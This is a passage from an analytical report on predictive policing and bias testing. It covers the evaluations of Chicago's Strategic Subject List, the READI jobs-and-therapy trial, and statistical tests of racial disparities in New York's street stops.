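They then ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis as if the list had started in an earlier month. Every false start date from October 2012 to March 2013 also produced a drop, and all six drops were larger than the one for the real date. Homicides had evidently begun falling faster before the list existed, so the researchers did not attribute the decline to the list.

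A citywide test was unlikely to detect a benefit. Only three of the 405 people killed in the year after the list began were on it. If police had saved all three, the monthly average would have fallen by 0.25 homicides. Preventing people on the list from killing others could have lowered it further, but probably not enough to be distinguishable from normal monthly variation.

#### Matching people on and off the list

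The department refused to choose people for the list at random, which would have been the most reliable way to test it. But it selected people unevenly, so many people left off the list had scores as high as some of those on it. The researchers drew their comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim.

Most of these people had much lower scores and fewer arrests than the people on the list, so the researchers weighted them. They estimated *p*, the probability that someone with a given age, arrest history and set of links would be put on the list, and gave each comparison person a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with a 50 percent chance of being listed counted as one person, and someone with a 1 percent chance as about a hundredth of a person. The weighted group carried about as much statistical information as 273 people.

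Weighting made the comparison group similar to the people on the list in most traits. People on the list averaged 18.9 past arrests, and the comparison group's average rose from 11.3 to 18.1 after weighting. Risk scores still differed, averaging 269 on the list and 209 in the comparison group, so the researchers adjusted for that difference in a regression.

The table gives the study's estimates of how likely each outcome was for people on the list, compared with similar people who were not on it. The 95 percent ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

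| Outcome within a year | Relative likelihood | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Murdered | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |

Saunders and colleagues concluded that people on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims. That fairly describes the estimates, but their ranges are so wide that the data are consistent with the list cutting the risk of being shot by more than half or raising it by three-quarters. The study is stronger evidence that police did little with the list than that a serious effort to protect the same people would fail. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, similarly blamed poor implementation more than the idea of prediction, according to Fortune (2016).

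### Why people on the list were arrested for more shootings

The only clear difference in the table is in arrests for shootings, and it is based on very few cases. Police arrested nine people on the list for shootings, compared with five in the matched group. Those counts suggest a ratio below two, so part of the 2.88 ratio comes from the statistical adjustment. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which made it more likely that one would show a striking result by chance.

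If the difference is real, the list might have made people more violent. Some earlier crime-prevention programs had backfired, and a man who feels watched or loses his friends' trust might arm himself. Saunders and colleagues thought this unlikely, since neither commanders nor the press had noticed a surge in shootings by people on the list. They tried to check whether the shootings came before or after the list began, but had dates for only five of the nine arrests. Four of those five shootings came after it began, similar to the proportion in the unmatched comparison group.

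The evidence counts against another possible explanation, that closer surveillance led police to solve more of the shootings that people on the list committed. People on the list were about 50 percent more likely than similar people to have at least one contact card, the form officers fill out after stopping someone, but the extra contact explained almost none of the difference in arrests. Surveillance that officers didn't record could still have contributed.

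The department told the researchers that after a shooting, investigators considered people on the list as possible suspects. This would raise arrests without extra stops, which fits the data. The researchers suggested that the program "may have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators", but they had no data on convictions. A detective who starts with a list of names may arrest more guilty people, more innocent people or both.

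The way police chose the names could also explain the result. The operations center used intelligence that the researchers did not have. If its staff picked people they already suspected of shooting others, those people would have been more likely to be arrested even without the list, and matching on arrests and scores can't remove that difference. The explanation that police used the list to find suspects has the most direct support, because police described doing so, but an excess of four arrests is too small to rule out selection or chance.

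### Robert McDaniel

The evaluation contains almost nothing about home visits, because only one district had a formal home-visit program during the pilot. In August 2013, Gorner's *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence* described visits to about two dozen people in Austin, on the city's West Side, including 22-year-old Robert McDaniel.

McDaniel had one misdemeanor conviction and had been arrested several times on suspicion of gambling, drug possession and domestic battery. Gorner thought he was probably listed because a friend he had grown up with had been fatally shot a year earlier. Police had once arrested the two together over marijuana. Barbara West, the district's police commander, told McDaniel that he could be killed too and that he would face consequences if he committed more crimes. A colleague from a criminal justice college offered him social services, which he said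 he was considering. But he was already worried that his neighbors had noticed the visit and would think he was a police informant.

According to McDaniel's account in The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021), officers began hanging around the shop where he worked and questioning his managers, and they charged him with possession after finding a little marijuana in the shop's safe. Friends stopped talking to him. He agreed to appear in a German documentary about predictive policing, hoping to clear his name, but the cameras made people more suspicious. Some time after the filming, a group of men he knew asked whether he was a snitch. A day or two later, someone shot him in the knee from a car. In August 2020, two gunmen shot him again in an alley near his home.

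A surveillance camera recorded the second shooting. The Verge could not confirm the details of the first with police records because McDaniel did not remember the date, and the department declined to comment on his case. McDaniel believes people shot him because the list made them think he was an informant.

His explanation is plausible, and he had described the same fear to Gorner years before either shooting. But the publicity may have mattered as much as the police visit. The model had also rated him high-risk because his friend was murdered, which had nothing to do with police attention, so he might have been shot even if he had never been on the list. One case can't settle this, but an evaluation of home visits would need to measure the danger that uniformed officers can create for someone by offering help in view of the neighbors.

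### The police reply, and what the score data contained

When RAND published its evaluation in 2016, the department replied that the results were out of date because it was already using Version 5. The model had changed a great deal. In the pilot, 29 of the 426 people listed, or 7 percent, were shot or arrested for a shooting or murder within a year. The model's designers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, a large improvement even allowing for the longer period. Some of the improvement could reflect how police used the list, because investigators were looking for suspects among the people on it, and an arrest for a shooting counted as a correct prediction.

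The reply did not address RAND's other main finding, that officers had no clear instructions on what to do with the names. Sheley complained to South Side Weekly that the department answered every criticism by saying it applied to an old version. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, nobody ever evaluated Versions 2 through 5, although the department had federal money to do it.

In 2017, after a long legal fight with the Sun-Times, the department released the Version 5 scores without names. Reporters and researchers could then check some of what police had said about the scores.

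#### Which inputs drove the scores

Age affected scores more than any other factor. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) used a regression to infer the formula from the scores, and estimated that each decade of age lowered a score by about 40 points. Nobody over 30 scored 480 or more. *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (Posadas, 2017), an analysis for Upturn, found that age accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in scores. Posadas concluded that the list added little to the familiar finding that people grow out of crime.

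That conclusion applies more to the file as a whole than to the top of the list. Only 3.6 percent of the people scored had been involved in a shooting or murder, according to Chicago magazine, so most of them differed far more in age than in their experience of violence. Among people of the same age, the other inputs determined who ranked highest. The New York Times found that being the victim of a shooting or assault raised a score much more than arrests for weapons or drugs. Gang affiliation, which police often cited to explain the city's violence, barely affected the score.

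#### High scores without a violent or gun arrest

The Sun-Times found that 153 people had the maximum score of 500, and that police had never arrested 20 of them for a gun or violent crime, according to the Associated Press' *Chicago police department defends use of watch list* (2017). About half the people at the top of the list had never been arrested for illegal gun possession. A police spokesman replied that people could be at high risk for other reasons, such as having been shot.

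That was true of most of the 20. According to South Side Weekly, only five people with perfect scores had neither been shot nor arrested for a violent or gun offense. Wernick looked up one of them, a teenager with four drug arrests, and said the teenager's score was high because many people arrested with him had been involved in shootings. A list of potential victims ought to include people like him, and including them is alarming mainly if officers treat a high score as a sign of guilt.

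Posadas also counted 133,474 people, a third of the file, who had never been arrested. This conflicts with reports by South Side Weekly and the Chicago Office of Inspector General that everyone with a score had at least one arrest. The arrest columns may have covered only certain offenses, so people with no entries could still have been arrested for others.

#### How many people police were watching

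The police spokesman said people came to the department's attention at scores of 250 and above. Posadas found 287,404 people above that level, or 72 percent of everyone scored. If the spokesman was right, about 24 people had come to the department's attention for each of its roughly 12,000 officers.

At other times police spoke of a much smaller group. In May 2016 Superintendent Eddie Johnson blamed much of the violence on about 1,300 people on the list. He also said that 78 percent of one weekend's homicide victims had been on the list (Miller, 2016, *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"*). If he meant that the victims had scores, the figure is of little use for judging the model, because 79 percent of homicide victims in RAND's data had an arrest record, and by 2016 a recent arrest was enough to get a score.

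The New York Times found that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 percent of the city's gun violence in 2016, which is far more than their share of the population but much less than police had implied. It also found that over a third of people with a score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder that year, and judged that the algorithm assessed risk well.

This second finding is weaker than it looks because the department last updated the scores in August 2016, after many of that year's shootings had already happened. Those shootings could have raised the same scores they were used to test. The New York Times estimated that being shot added about 20 points and considered the effect small, but 20 points would lift someone from 410 into the top 1,400. A proper test would use only shootings that happened after the scores were calculated.

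Race was not an input, but 56 percent of Black men in Chicago aged 20 to 29 had a score, according to Chicago magazine. Since even a very low score required an arrest, having a score meant only that police had arrested the man at least once in four years, though the magazine took it to mean that the city considered him at risk of involvement in violence. Wernick said his test of the model had found that people at the same risk got the same score regardless of race. He did not publish the test, and its result would depend on how he measured risk. If he counted arrests for shootings as well as injuries, any bias in whom police arrested would have affected the measure.

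### The 2020 advisory and the end of the program

The department replaced the list with the Crime and Victimization Risk Model in January 2019 and shut down the new model on November 1. The Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed the last version of the list and the new model, then published its advisory in January 2020.

The office judged the scores and tiers too unreliable to be an adequate basis for police work, but it did not test how well they predicted shootings. The department had promised daily updates in its written policy, yet the scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. People who had stayed out of trouble for two years therefore kept their old scores, and people first arrested in 2017 had none. A small share of records also contained errors. Some lacked an age at latest arrest, the most influential input, some showed criminal activity after the person's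 recorded death, and others listed more weapons incidents over four years than over ten.

Officers also misunderstood what the scores meant. The only training material for commanders dated from Version 3 and described inputs that the department no longer used. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of people with scores were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer believed that all of them were gang members. The true figure was 16.3 percent, even by the department's own gang records. An officer who shared the intelligence officer's belief would have treated even a low score as a sign of gang membership.

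The department had been sharing the scores with the county sheriff since 2015, although senior police staff told the inspector general's office that no outside agency had access to them. It also sometimes sent scores to prosecutors, and in daily emails it sometimes told the mayor's office whether a shooting victim or suspect had one. None of these agencies received guidelines on how to use the scores.

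The office was also concerned about arrests that never led to a conviction. Several inputs counted arrests as if the person had committed the crime, so someone acquitted in court kept the higher score. If that score led to a home visit, he could face harsher charges the next time police arrested him. The office took no position on whether arrests alone help predict shootings. They may well, since the people police arrest tend to be in dangerous places and company, whether or not they are guilty. That would be a reason to offer someone help, but not to charge him more severely.

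The advisory gives no single reason for the shutdown. The Verge attributed it to bad publicity, but the timing suggests that money mattered at least as much. The federal grant ran out in September 2019, and in January of that year the department still had no plan for continuing without it. When the department announced in August that it would end the program, it had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The home visits continued after the scores were gone, and people whom police chose for visits by other means could still face the harsher charges.

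## Predicting who will be shot in order to offer help

In August 2017, while Chicago police were still using the Strategic Subject List, the nonprofit Heartland Alliance began offering jobs and therapy to men at high risk of shooting someone or being shot. Some of the names came from a statistical model built on police records. Researchers assigned the offers at random, which the police department had refused to do with its own list. Several of the researchers then built a second model and measured how well it predicted shootings.

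### Predicting injuries instead of arrests

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes the second model, which estimates a person's chance of being shot within 18 months. The researchers chose not to predict arrests for shootings. In the first half of the 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than 10 percent of nonfatal shootings. If police pursue suspects from some groups harder, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk that people in those groups will shoot someone. No test could reveal the error, because the shooter is unknown in most cases. Later versions of the Strategic Subject List had this weakness because they predicted a mixture of injuries and arrests.

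Records of gunshot injuries depend much less on police, because hospitals must report them. Heller and colleagues still checked whether some injuries were missing. Police counts for 2018 and 2019 were within about 1 percent of counts by the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group, but the archive gets some of its information from police. Deaths provide a better check because police almost always learn about them. If many wounded people were avoiding hospitals, deaths would make up an unusually large share of recorded shootings. In Chicago, they made up between 14 and 18 percent from 2014 to 2019, compared with 22 percent nationally.

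The model's inputs still depend heavily on policing. It made predictions only for people with at least one arrest or two reports of being a crime victim in the previous 50 months. It used 1,411 facts about each person, including age, race, home police beat, and arrests and victimizations of many kinds over various periods. It also counted arrests and victimizations among people linked to the person through a shared criminal incident. When the researchers ranked the inputs by how much separate information each provided, the number of arrests in the past two years came first. The gang that police had most recently recorded for the person came second, although gang affiliation had barely affected scores on the Strategic Subject List.

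### How many victims the model found

Heller and colleagues used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. They trained the model on data from earlier years and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 1, 2018, using only information recorded before that date. This test was harder than the one Green and colleagues used for their contagion model, because that model relied on some co-arrest ties that police had not yet recorded at the time of the prediction.

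Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) were shot, which is 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. But those 83 were only 2 percent of the 4,244 people shot in the city during the period. A longer list of 4,244 names, matching the number of victims, contained 486 of the victims.

The model missed the rest because a third of the city's victims had too little recent contact with police to get a prediction, and most of those who got one ranked too low. Victims on the longer list had averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for victims who had a prediction but ranked below the list's cutoff. The model seems best at distinguishing levels of risk among people whom police arrest often.

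Simpler models did nearly as well.

| Method | Information used | Victims in top 500 | Victims in top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | All 1,411 inputs | 83 | 486 |
| Gradient boosting | Everything except network ties | 76 | 483 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 inputs | 83 | 464 |
| Gradient boosting | The person's own arrests | 88 | 446 |
| Gradient boosting | Age, sex, race and location | 65 | 338 |
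| Linear regression | All 1,411 inputs | 74 | 443 |
| Linear regression | 10 inputs | 63 | 419 |

Most of the differences in the top 500 could be due to chance, since the 95 percent range for the full model runs from 67 to 100 victims. On the longer list, a linear formula with ten inputs found 86 percent as many victims as the full model. A city could print such a formula on one page, and people could check their own scores.

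Without the network inputs, the forecast identified only three fewer victims out of 486. This suggests that a program could choose people for long-term help without data on whom they know. The result provides little evidence about whether shootings spread between associates, because a person's own arrest record contains much of the same information, and a forecast made once for 18 months cannot respond when a friend is shot in the sixth month.

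### Checks by race

If police arrest Black men more readily than others who behave the same way, the arrest counts might inflate Black men's predicted risk of being shot. Heller and colleagues could check for this because shootings are well measured. Black men accounted for 76 percent of the expected number of victims, calculated by adding up everyone's predicted risk, and 78 percent of the actual victims who had a prediction. Among the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk, Black men had an average predicted risk of 11.3 percent, and 11.7 percent were shot. Hispanic men in this group had an average predicted risk of 10.8 percent, and 8.6 percent were shot, but there were only 370 of them, so the gap could be due to chance. Removing race from the inputs made almost no difference.

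The results are good evidence that the model does not overestimate Black men's risk on average, but they do not show that it ranks individuals fairly. Suppose two Black men of the same age face the same danger, but one lives where officers make more arrests. The model will probably rank that man higher, and he may get the last open place in a program. The model's average estimate for Black men can still be right, because overestimating his risk offsets underestimating the other man's.

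Uneven policing also affects who gets a prediction. About 74 percent of Black male victims had one, compared with 54 percent of Hispanic male victims and 44 percent of White male victims. If predictions are used to offer help, people whom police rarely encounter miss out, women most of all. Women were 13 percent of the city's shooting victims, but only one woman was among the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk. Heller and colleagues suggest that domestic shootings may be harder to predict from police records, though their data do not include the circumstances of each shooting.

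### The READI trial

The jobs program was the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, which operated in five of the city's most violent neighborhoods. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of the program with 2,456 men. The researchers had planned for 3,000, but the pandemic ended recruitment in March 2020. Before the trial, police had arrested 98 percent of the men, an average of more than 17 times each, and 35 percent had been shot.

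The men came from three sources. The researchers' earlier algorithm ranked people by their risk of becoming a victim of a violent gun crime, or being arrested for one, within 18 months. Outreach workers from community organizations referred men they believed to be in the most danger. A smaller group came from jail, prison and parole. Within each source, a lottery gave about half the men an offer and left the rest free to look for help elsewhere.

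The offer was a subsidized job for up to 18 months, at 29.5 hours a week and initially $11 an hour. Most men started in crews that cleaned parks or packed meals. Three mornings a week, they attended group sessions based on cognitive behavioral therapy, where they practiced noticing angry or fearful thoughts before acting on them. They received $25 for each session. Staff also helped with housing, addiction treatment and legal problems.

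Overall, 55 percent of the men offered the program started it. The rate was 78 percent for men referred by outreach workers, 60 percent for those leaving jail or prison and 37 percent for those chosen by the algorithm. Outreach workers could not find many of the men the algorithm chose.

Over 20 months, the control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations for every 100 men, 2.7 times the rate for other young men in the same neighborhoods. The men chosen by the algorithm and those chosen by outreach workers had similar rates of gun violence, although the algorithm had predicted a risk of 14 percent for the first group and 9 percent for the second. The outreach workers evidently knew about dangers that did not appear in police records.

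#### What changed for participants

The trial's main outcome, which the researchers chose before the results came in, was an index that averaged three measures of serious violence. The index was 0.049 standard deviations lower for participants than for similar men in the control group (*p* = 0.26). If the program had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the trial found no clear effect on its main outcome.

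The three measures moved in different directions.

| Measure over 20 months | Change | Change per 100 participants | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −65% | −2.2 | 0.13 |
| Times shot or killed | −12% | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +11% | +0.6 | 0.7 |

The fall in shooting arrests had a *p*-value of 0.05 before adjustment for multiple tests. The adjustment is necessary because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With three independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 percent. Bhatt and colleagues had planned to count all arrests for serious violence together. They separated out shootings and homicides after seeing how high the men's risk was, and they included the extra test in their adjustment.

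A fall of 65 percent would be very large, but it amounts to only about 15 arrests among roughly 675 participants. Police solve few shootings, so arrests are a noisy measure of who is shooting people. The comparison also assumes that the program did not change a man's chance of being caught. The decline was mostly in arrests for shootings and homicides that happened on weekends, so it does not seem to come from keeping men busy at work.

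The results were stronger for men referred by outreach workers, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. In that group the index fell by 0.13 standard deviations (adjusted *p* = 0.03). Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent (adjusted *p* = 0.03), and victimizations fell by 43 percent (adjusted *p* = 0.08). The researchers found no clear effect among men chosen by the algorithm, but so few of them joined that the study could have missed a substantial benefit.

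Within the outreach group, the improvement came from the minority of men whom the algorithm also rated as higher risk. Bhatt and colleagues could not fully explain this. Those men did not consistently join at higher rates or work more hours. The pattern might mean that programs should have outreach workers suggest names and a model screen them. But it comes from small subgroups, and the researchers call it exploratory. The trial gives no direct evidence that an algorithm's list, used alone, reduces shootings.

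#### Later follow-ups

The researchers planned another analysis at 40 months, which could show whether any benefit lasts after the job ends. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Community Violence Intervention* page lists no such results. It links the program to a report based on interviews and observation, in which the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025) suggests that the therapy may be critical, because earlier jobs-only programs did not reduce violence. The trial can't test this idea because it offered jobs and therapy together.

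Another Chicago outreach program had similar results. According to *Gun Violence Exposure and the Perceived Need to Carry a Firearm*, Ross and colleagues found that participants were no less likely to be shot, but those who completed the program were 73 percent less likely to be arrested for a violent crime. Men who finish a program probably differ from those who drop out, so the arrest finding is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide.

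### What a wrong prediction costs

Of the 500 people the later model ranked as most likely to be shot, five out of six were not shot within 18 months. How much that matters depends on how the list is used.

Suppose a city puts all 500 through a program like READI, which cost about $52,000 per participant. That would cost $26 million, of which $21.7 million would go to the 417 people who would not have been shot even without the program. If the program halves the risk of being shot, it would prevent about 42 shootings, for roughly $630,000 each. Heller and colleagues put the social cost of a gunshot injury at $2.3 million, based on a survey of what Americans would pay to reduce gun violence. By that measure the program is well worth its cost, even though most of the money goes to people the model was wrong about.

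More generally, if *p* is a person's risk of being shot, *e* the share of that risk the program removes, *V* the value of preventing a shooting and *C* the cost of a place, the offer pays for itself when:

*p* × *e* × *V* > *C*

If *e* is one-half, the break-even risk is 4.5 percent, far below the 16.6 percent risk in the top 500. But READI reduced the risk of being shot by an estimated 12 percent, which raises the break-even risk to about 19 percent, above the risk even in the top 500. The case for such a program therefore depends at least as much on how well it works as on how well the model predicts.

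Bhatt and colleagues calculated that READI's benefits were between 4 and 18 times its costs, partly because they counted the shootings that participants might otherwise have committed. To get the higher figure, they scaled up each avoided arrest to account for crimes that police never solve. If police make an arrest in one shooting out of 20, for example, one fewer arrest counts as 20 fewer shootings. This adjustment may be reasonable on average, but it magnifies any chance difference in a small number of arrests.

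A man who did not need the job for his safety still gets wages and therapy. The main loss falls on whoever would otherwise have had his place. Because the list is so short, halving the risk of all 500 people on it would prevent only about 1 percent of the city's shootings.

If the city also gave this list to police, and officers stopped each person on it one extra time a month, they would make 9,000 extra stops over 18 months, about 7,500 of them involving people who would not have been shot. Each stop does some harm, so the calculation must also include the harm to everyone on the list, whether or not the prediction was right. The benefit is also doubtful, because stopping a likely victim does not obviously protect him.

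The list is even less suitable for finding shooters. Police arrested 32 of the 500 people on it for a shooting during the period. Some of the others may have shot someone without being caught, but a model of who gets shot cannot identify them. Heller and colleagues say their results provide no basis for treating the risk of being shot and the risk of shooting someone as interchangeable. They add that a prediction alone may not amount to the reasonable suspicion that a stop requires, especially since police actions can raise someone's predicted risk.

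### Police data, stigma and consent

Even when the purpose is to help, the method relies on giving outside organizations names drawn from police files. In READI, the researchers gave community organizations only publicly available information about the men the algorithm chose, and shared nothing about the men with police. They developed the approach with people from the affected neighborhoods. These safeguards protected the men in this program, but they depend on whoever runs it. The police department holds the records and could build a similar model for its own use, as it had already done with the Strategic Subject List.

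Being singled out can also be dangerous. Robert McDaniel believed his neighbors took him for an informant because police had visited him. An outreach worker is less likely to cause that suspicion than a uniformed officer, but Heller and colleagues acknowledge that a careless offer could stigmatize or endanger someone even when the prediction is correct. READI also brought together men from rival groups. Staff described frequent fights and occasional gun violence at program sites, and the program drove participants to and from work partly for their safety. Accepting the job could have increased the risk to someone who was not in much danger to begin with.

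Consent is harder to arrange. Any man could turn down the job, but the algorithm had already ranked him before an outreach worker spoke to him. Men it chose who then lost the lottery probably never found out they had been chosen, since outreach workers usually had no information about them. The researchers stress that participation was voluntary, which answers the objection to pressuring people into a program but not the objection to scoring them without asking.

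Heller and colleagues reply that ignoring the data has drawbacks too. Outreach workers can refer only people they know about, and their organizations have reasons to favor those who are easiest to find and serve. Only 35 of the men outreach workers first referred to READI had already entered the trial through the algorithm, so the two methods mostly found different people. The researchers consider police records useful partly because police are often the main public institution in these men's lives. In a city where health and social services had more contact with them, a model could use other records.

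## Testing New York's street stops for racial bias

Heller and colleagues could check their forecasts for racial bias because hospitals report gunshot injuries no matter whom police suspect. Street stops have no comparable outside record. Officers are supposed to fill out a form for each person they stop, but nobody counts the people they saw but did not stop. Researchers have tried several methods to make up for the missing data, and their results differed enough that both sides in *Floyd v. City of New York* called statistical experts.

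### Comparing stops with a benchmark

The simplest test compares each group's share of stops with its share of some reference population, called a benchmark. The disparity between Black and white people is:

(Black share of stops ÷ Black share of benchmark) ÷ (white share of stops ÷ white share of benchmark)

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) compares each group's share of stops with its share of the city's population. Its *Stop-and-Frisk Data* reports that Black people made up 52 percent of recorded stops from 2003 to 2024 and 23 percent of the population, while white people made up 10 percent of stops and 33 percent of the population. Officers stopped Black New Yorkers about 7.5 times as often per capita as white New Yorkers.

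That ratio measures how unequally stops are distributed among the city's residents, but it can't show why. Police send more officers to places with more reported violence, and Black and Latino residents are more likely to live there. A useful benchmark would be the number of people an unbiased officer would have had reason to stop, but no such count exists.

In 2007, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Alex Kiss and the criminologist Jeffrey Fagan published an analysis that used earlier arrests as a substitute. They had records of about 125,000 stops over 15 months in 1998 and 1999. For each precinct, racial group and type of suspected crime, they took the number of arrests in 1997 as a rough measure of how much of that crime the group committed. In simplified form, their model was:

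expected stops = (15 ÷ 12) × arrests in 1997 × exp(race effect + precinct effect)

The fraction scales a year of arrests to a 15-month period. The precinct effect accounts for anything that leads police to stop everyone more often in one precinct than in another, so the race effect reflects only differences between groups in the same precinct.

Relative to their arrests in 1997, Black people were stopped for suspected violent crimes about 2.5 times as often as white people, and Hispanic people 1.9 times as often. The ratios for weapons offenses were 1.8 and 1.6. For property and drug crimes, which accounted for fewer stops, officers stopped white people somewhat more often by the same measure. These estimates may understate bias, because any bias in the 1997 arrests would make the extra stops look justified. Adjusting for precinct would also hide any bias in how aggressively police worked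 in whole neighborhoods.

Later that year the RAND Corporation published a study by Greg Ridgeway that found much smaller gaps. The NYPD had asked for the study after recorded stops rose to about 500,000 in 2006. Ridgeway tried several benchmarks, and the results differed. Officers stopped Black people at about the rate expected from their share of arrests. But officers stopped Black people 20 to 30 percent less often than expected from their share of the suspects described by victims and witnesses, and Hispanic people 5 to 10 percent more often.

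Ridgeway also compared officers with colleagues who worked in similar places at similar times. Of the 2,756 officers who made the most stops, this test flagged about half of 1 percent for stopping unusually many Black or Hispanic people. The test can identify an officer who is out of line with the rest of the department, but it can miss a bias that most officers share, because it compares officers only with each other.

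Part of the difference between the two studies could reflect real change, since stops multiplied between 1998 and 2006. But the choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Suspect descriptions are an attractive benchmark because they don't depend on where police patrol. They come mostly from violent crimes, though, and officers made many stops for trespassing, drugs or suspected weapons, where no victim had described anyone.

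The same disagreement appears within a more recent analysis. In *Twentieth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2024), Mylan Denerstein, the lawyer who monitors the NYPD's stops for the federal court, compared stops and arrests in 2021 and 2022. Black residents' stop rate was 6.3 times that of a combined group of white, Asian and other residents, and their arrest rate was 5.9 times that group's, so the two disparities were about the same.

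Her team then used crime and poverty as the benchmark instead of arrests. Before adjustment, police in an average small neighborhood stopped 5.2 Black people for each person in the combined group. After the researchers adjusted for borough, the previous month's crime and disadvantage, the ratio was still about four. Someone who trusts arrests as a measure of offending could conclude that little is wrong, but if arrests share the bias of stops, a large gap remains unexplained.

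### Hit rates

Comparing hit rates avoids having to choose a benchmark because it uses data only on the people police stopped. If officers require the same level of suspicion for everyone, the argument goes, stops of each group should turn up weapons about equally often. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers stop its members on weaker evidence.

Gelman, Fagan and Kiss found that officers arrested 1 in 7.9 white people they stopped, 1 in 8.8 Hispanic people and 1 in 9.5 Black people. Arrest rates are an imperfect test for bias because officers decide whom to arrest. If officers arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in white people, the arrest rate for Black people will rise and hide the weaker grounds for stopping them.

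Officers have less room for judgment when the outcome measured is a weapon seizure. In the 4.4 million stops at issue in *Floyd*, from January 2004 to June 2012, officers seized a weapon in 1.0 percent of stops of Black people, 1.1 percent of stops of Hispanic people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people. That is about one seizure for every 100 stops of Black people and one for every 71 stops of white people.

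Supporters of the stops argued that few people were carrying weapons because they expected police to stop them. Deterrence might explain a low hit rate overall. It could also explain the racial gap if Black New Yorkers had more reason to expect a stop, but that explanation depends on the unequal treatment the test is meant to detect.

### Estimating the odds behind each stop

An average hit rate combines stops based on strong evidence with stops based on weak evidence. In their 2016 paper *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff instead estimated the odds of finding a weapon for each stop. They studied about 760,000 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer reported suspecting criminal possession of a weapon.

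Their model used only information available to the officer before any search. This included the person's age, sex, race and build, the time and precinct, and whether the stop was on the street, in public housing or on transit. The model also used the reasons the officer ticked on the form, such as a suspicious bulge or "furtive movements", and how often recent stops nearby had found weapons. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to earlier stops and used it to predict which stops in 2011 and 2012 would find a weapon.

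In more than 40 percent of the later stops, the chance of finding a weapon was below 1 percent. When officers did find one, it was usually a knife. Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but it is hard to argue that a chance below 1 percent meets the standard.

These very weak stops made up 49 percent of weapon stops for Black people, 34 percent for Hispanic people and 19 percent for white people. Goel and his coauthors traced the gap to two causes. Police stopped people of every race on weaker grounds in high-crime neighborhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic, especially in public housing. The gap narrowed but did not close when the researchers compared people stopped in similar places, so officers also seemed to need less evidence to stop a Black or Hispanic person than a white person in the same place.

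The location effect is harder to interpret than the gap between people in the same place. A department might accept more fruitless stops where shootings are common. But residents of those neighborhoods then undergo many more searches that find nothing, even if officers treat everyone there alike.

The researchers also asked what would happen if officers made only the most promising stops. The 6 percent with the highest estimated odds accounted for a majority of the weapons found, and the people in them were less disproportionately Black and Hispanic. Officers can't run a regression on the sidewalk, so the paper proposed a score:

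- 3 points for a suspicious object
- 1 point for a suspicious bulge
- 1 point for sights or sounds of criminal activity

An officer would make a stop only if the total reached a cutoff, which could vary by location. "Furtive movements", one of the most common reasons officers gave, earned no points. The simple score did almost as well as the full model.

The score might work less well once officers' stops depended on it, because officers choose what to write. The *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) later found officers using near-identical wording to justify different weapon stops, with several describing an "L-shaped object" or a "rectangular bulge". If a stop were permissible mainly when an officer reported a suspicious object, officers might report more of them, and a ticked box would soon become a weaker predictor of a weapon.

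### When equal treatment produces unequal hit rates

Even a well-measured hit rate can mislead as a test of bias. Bias means that officers require less evidence to stop members of one group than another. The weakest stops officers make show how much evidence they require, but the hit rate averages over all stops, so it also depends on how many stronger cases they find. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

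In an invented example, officers can judge each person's chance of carrying a weapon. In the upper half of the table, they stop anyone with at least a 5 percent chance, regardless of group. In the lower half, they keep that threshold for group B but require at least a 10 percent chance for group A.

| Threshold | Group | People stopped | Weapons found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for both | A | 100 with a 6% chance, 100 with a 30% chance | 36 | 18% |
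| 5% for both | B | 300 with a 6% chance, 100 with a 30% chance | 48 | 12% |
| 10% for A | A | 100 with a 20% chance | 20 | 20% |
| 5% for B | B | 200 with a 6% chance, 100 with a 48% chance | 60 | 20% |

In the upper half, the officers are fair, but group B has a lower hit rate because more of its members are just above the threshold. In the lower half, the officers stop people in group B whom they would ignore in group A, and the hit rates are identical. A hit-rate test would find bias only in the fair department.

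This problem also affects the stop-level results because, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) points out, Goel, Rao and Shroff's analysis is a form of outcome test. If a larger share of the Black people whom officers observed had a very low chance of carrying a weapon, police could make more weak stops of Black people while applying the same low threshold to everyone. Police would still be stopping hundreds of thousands of people on almost no evidence.

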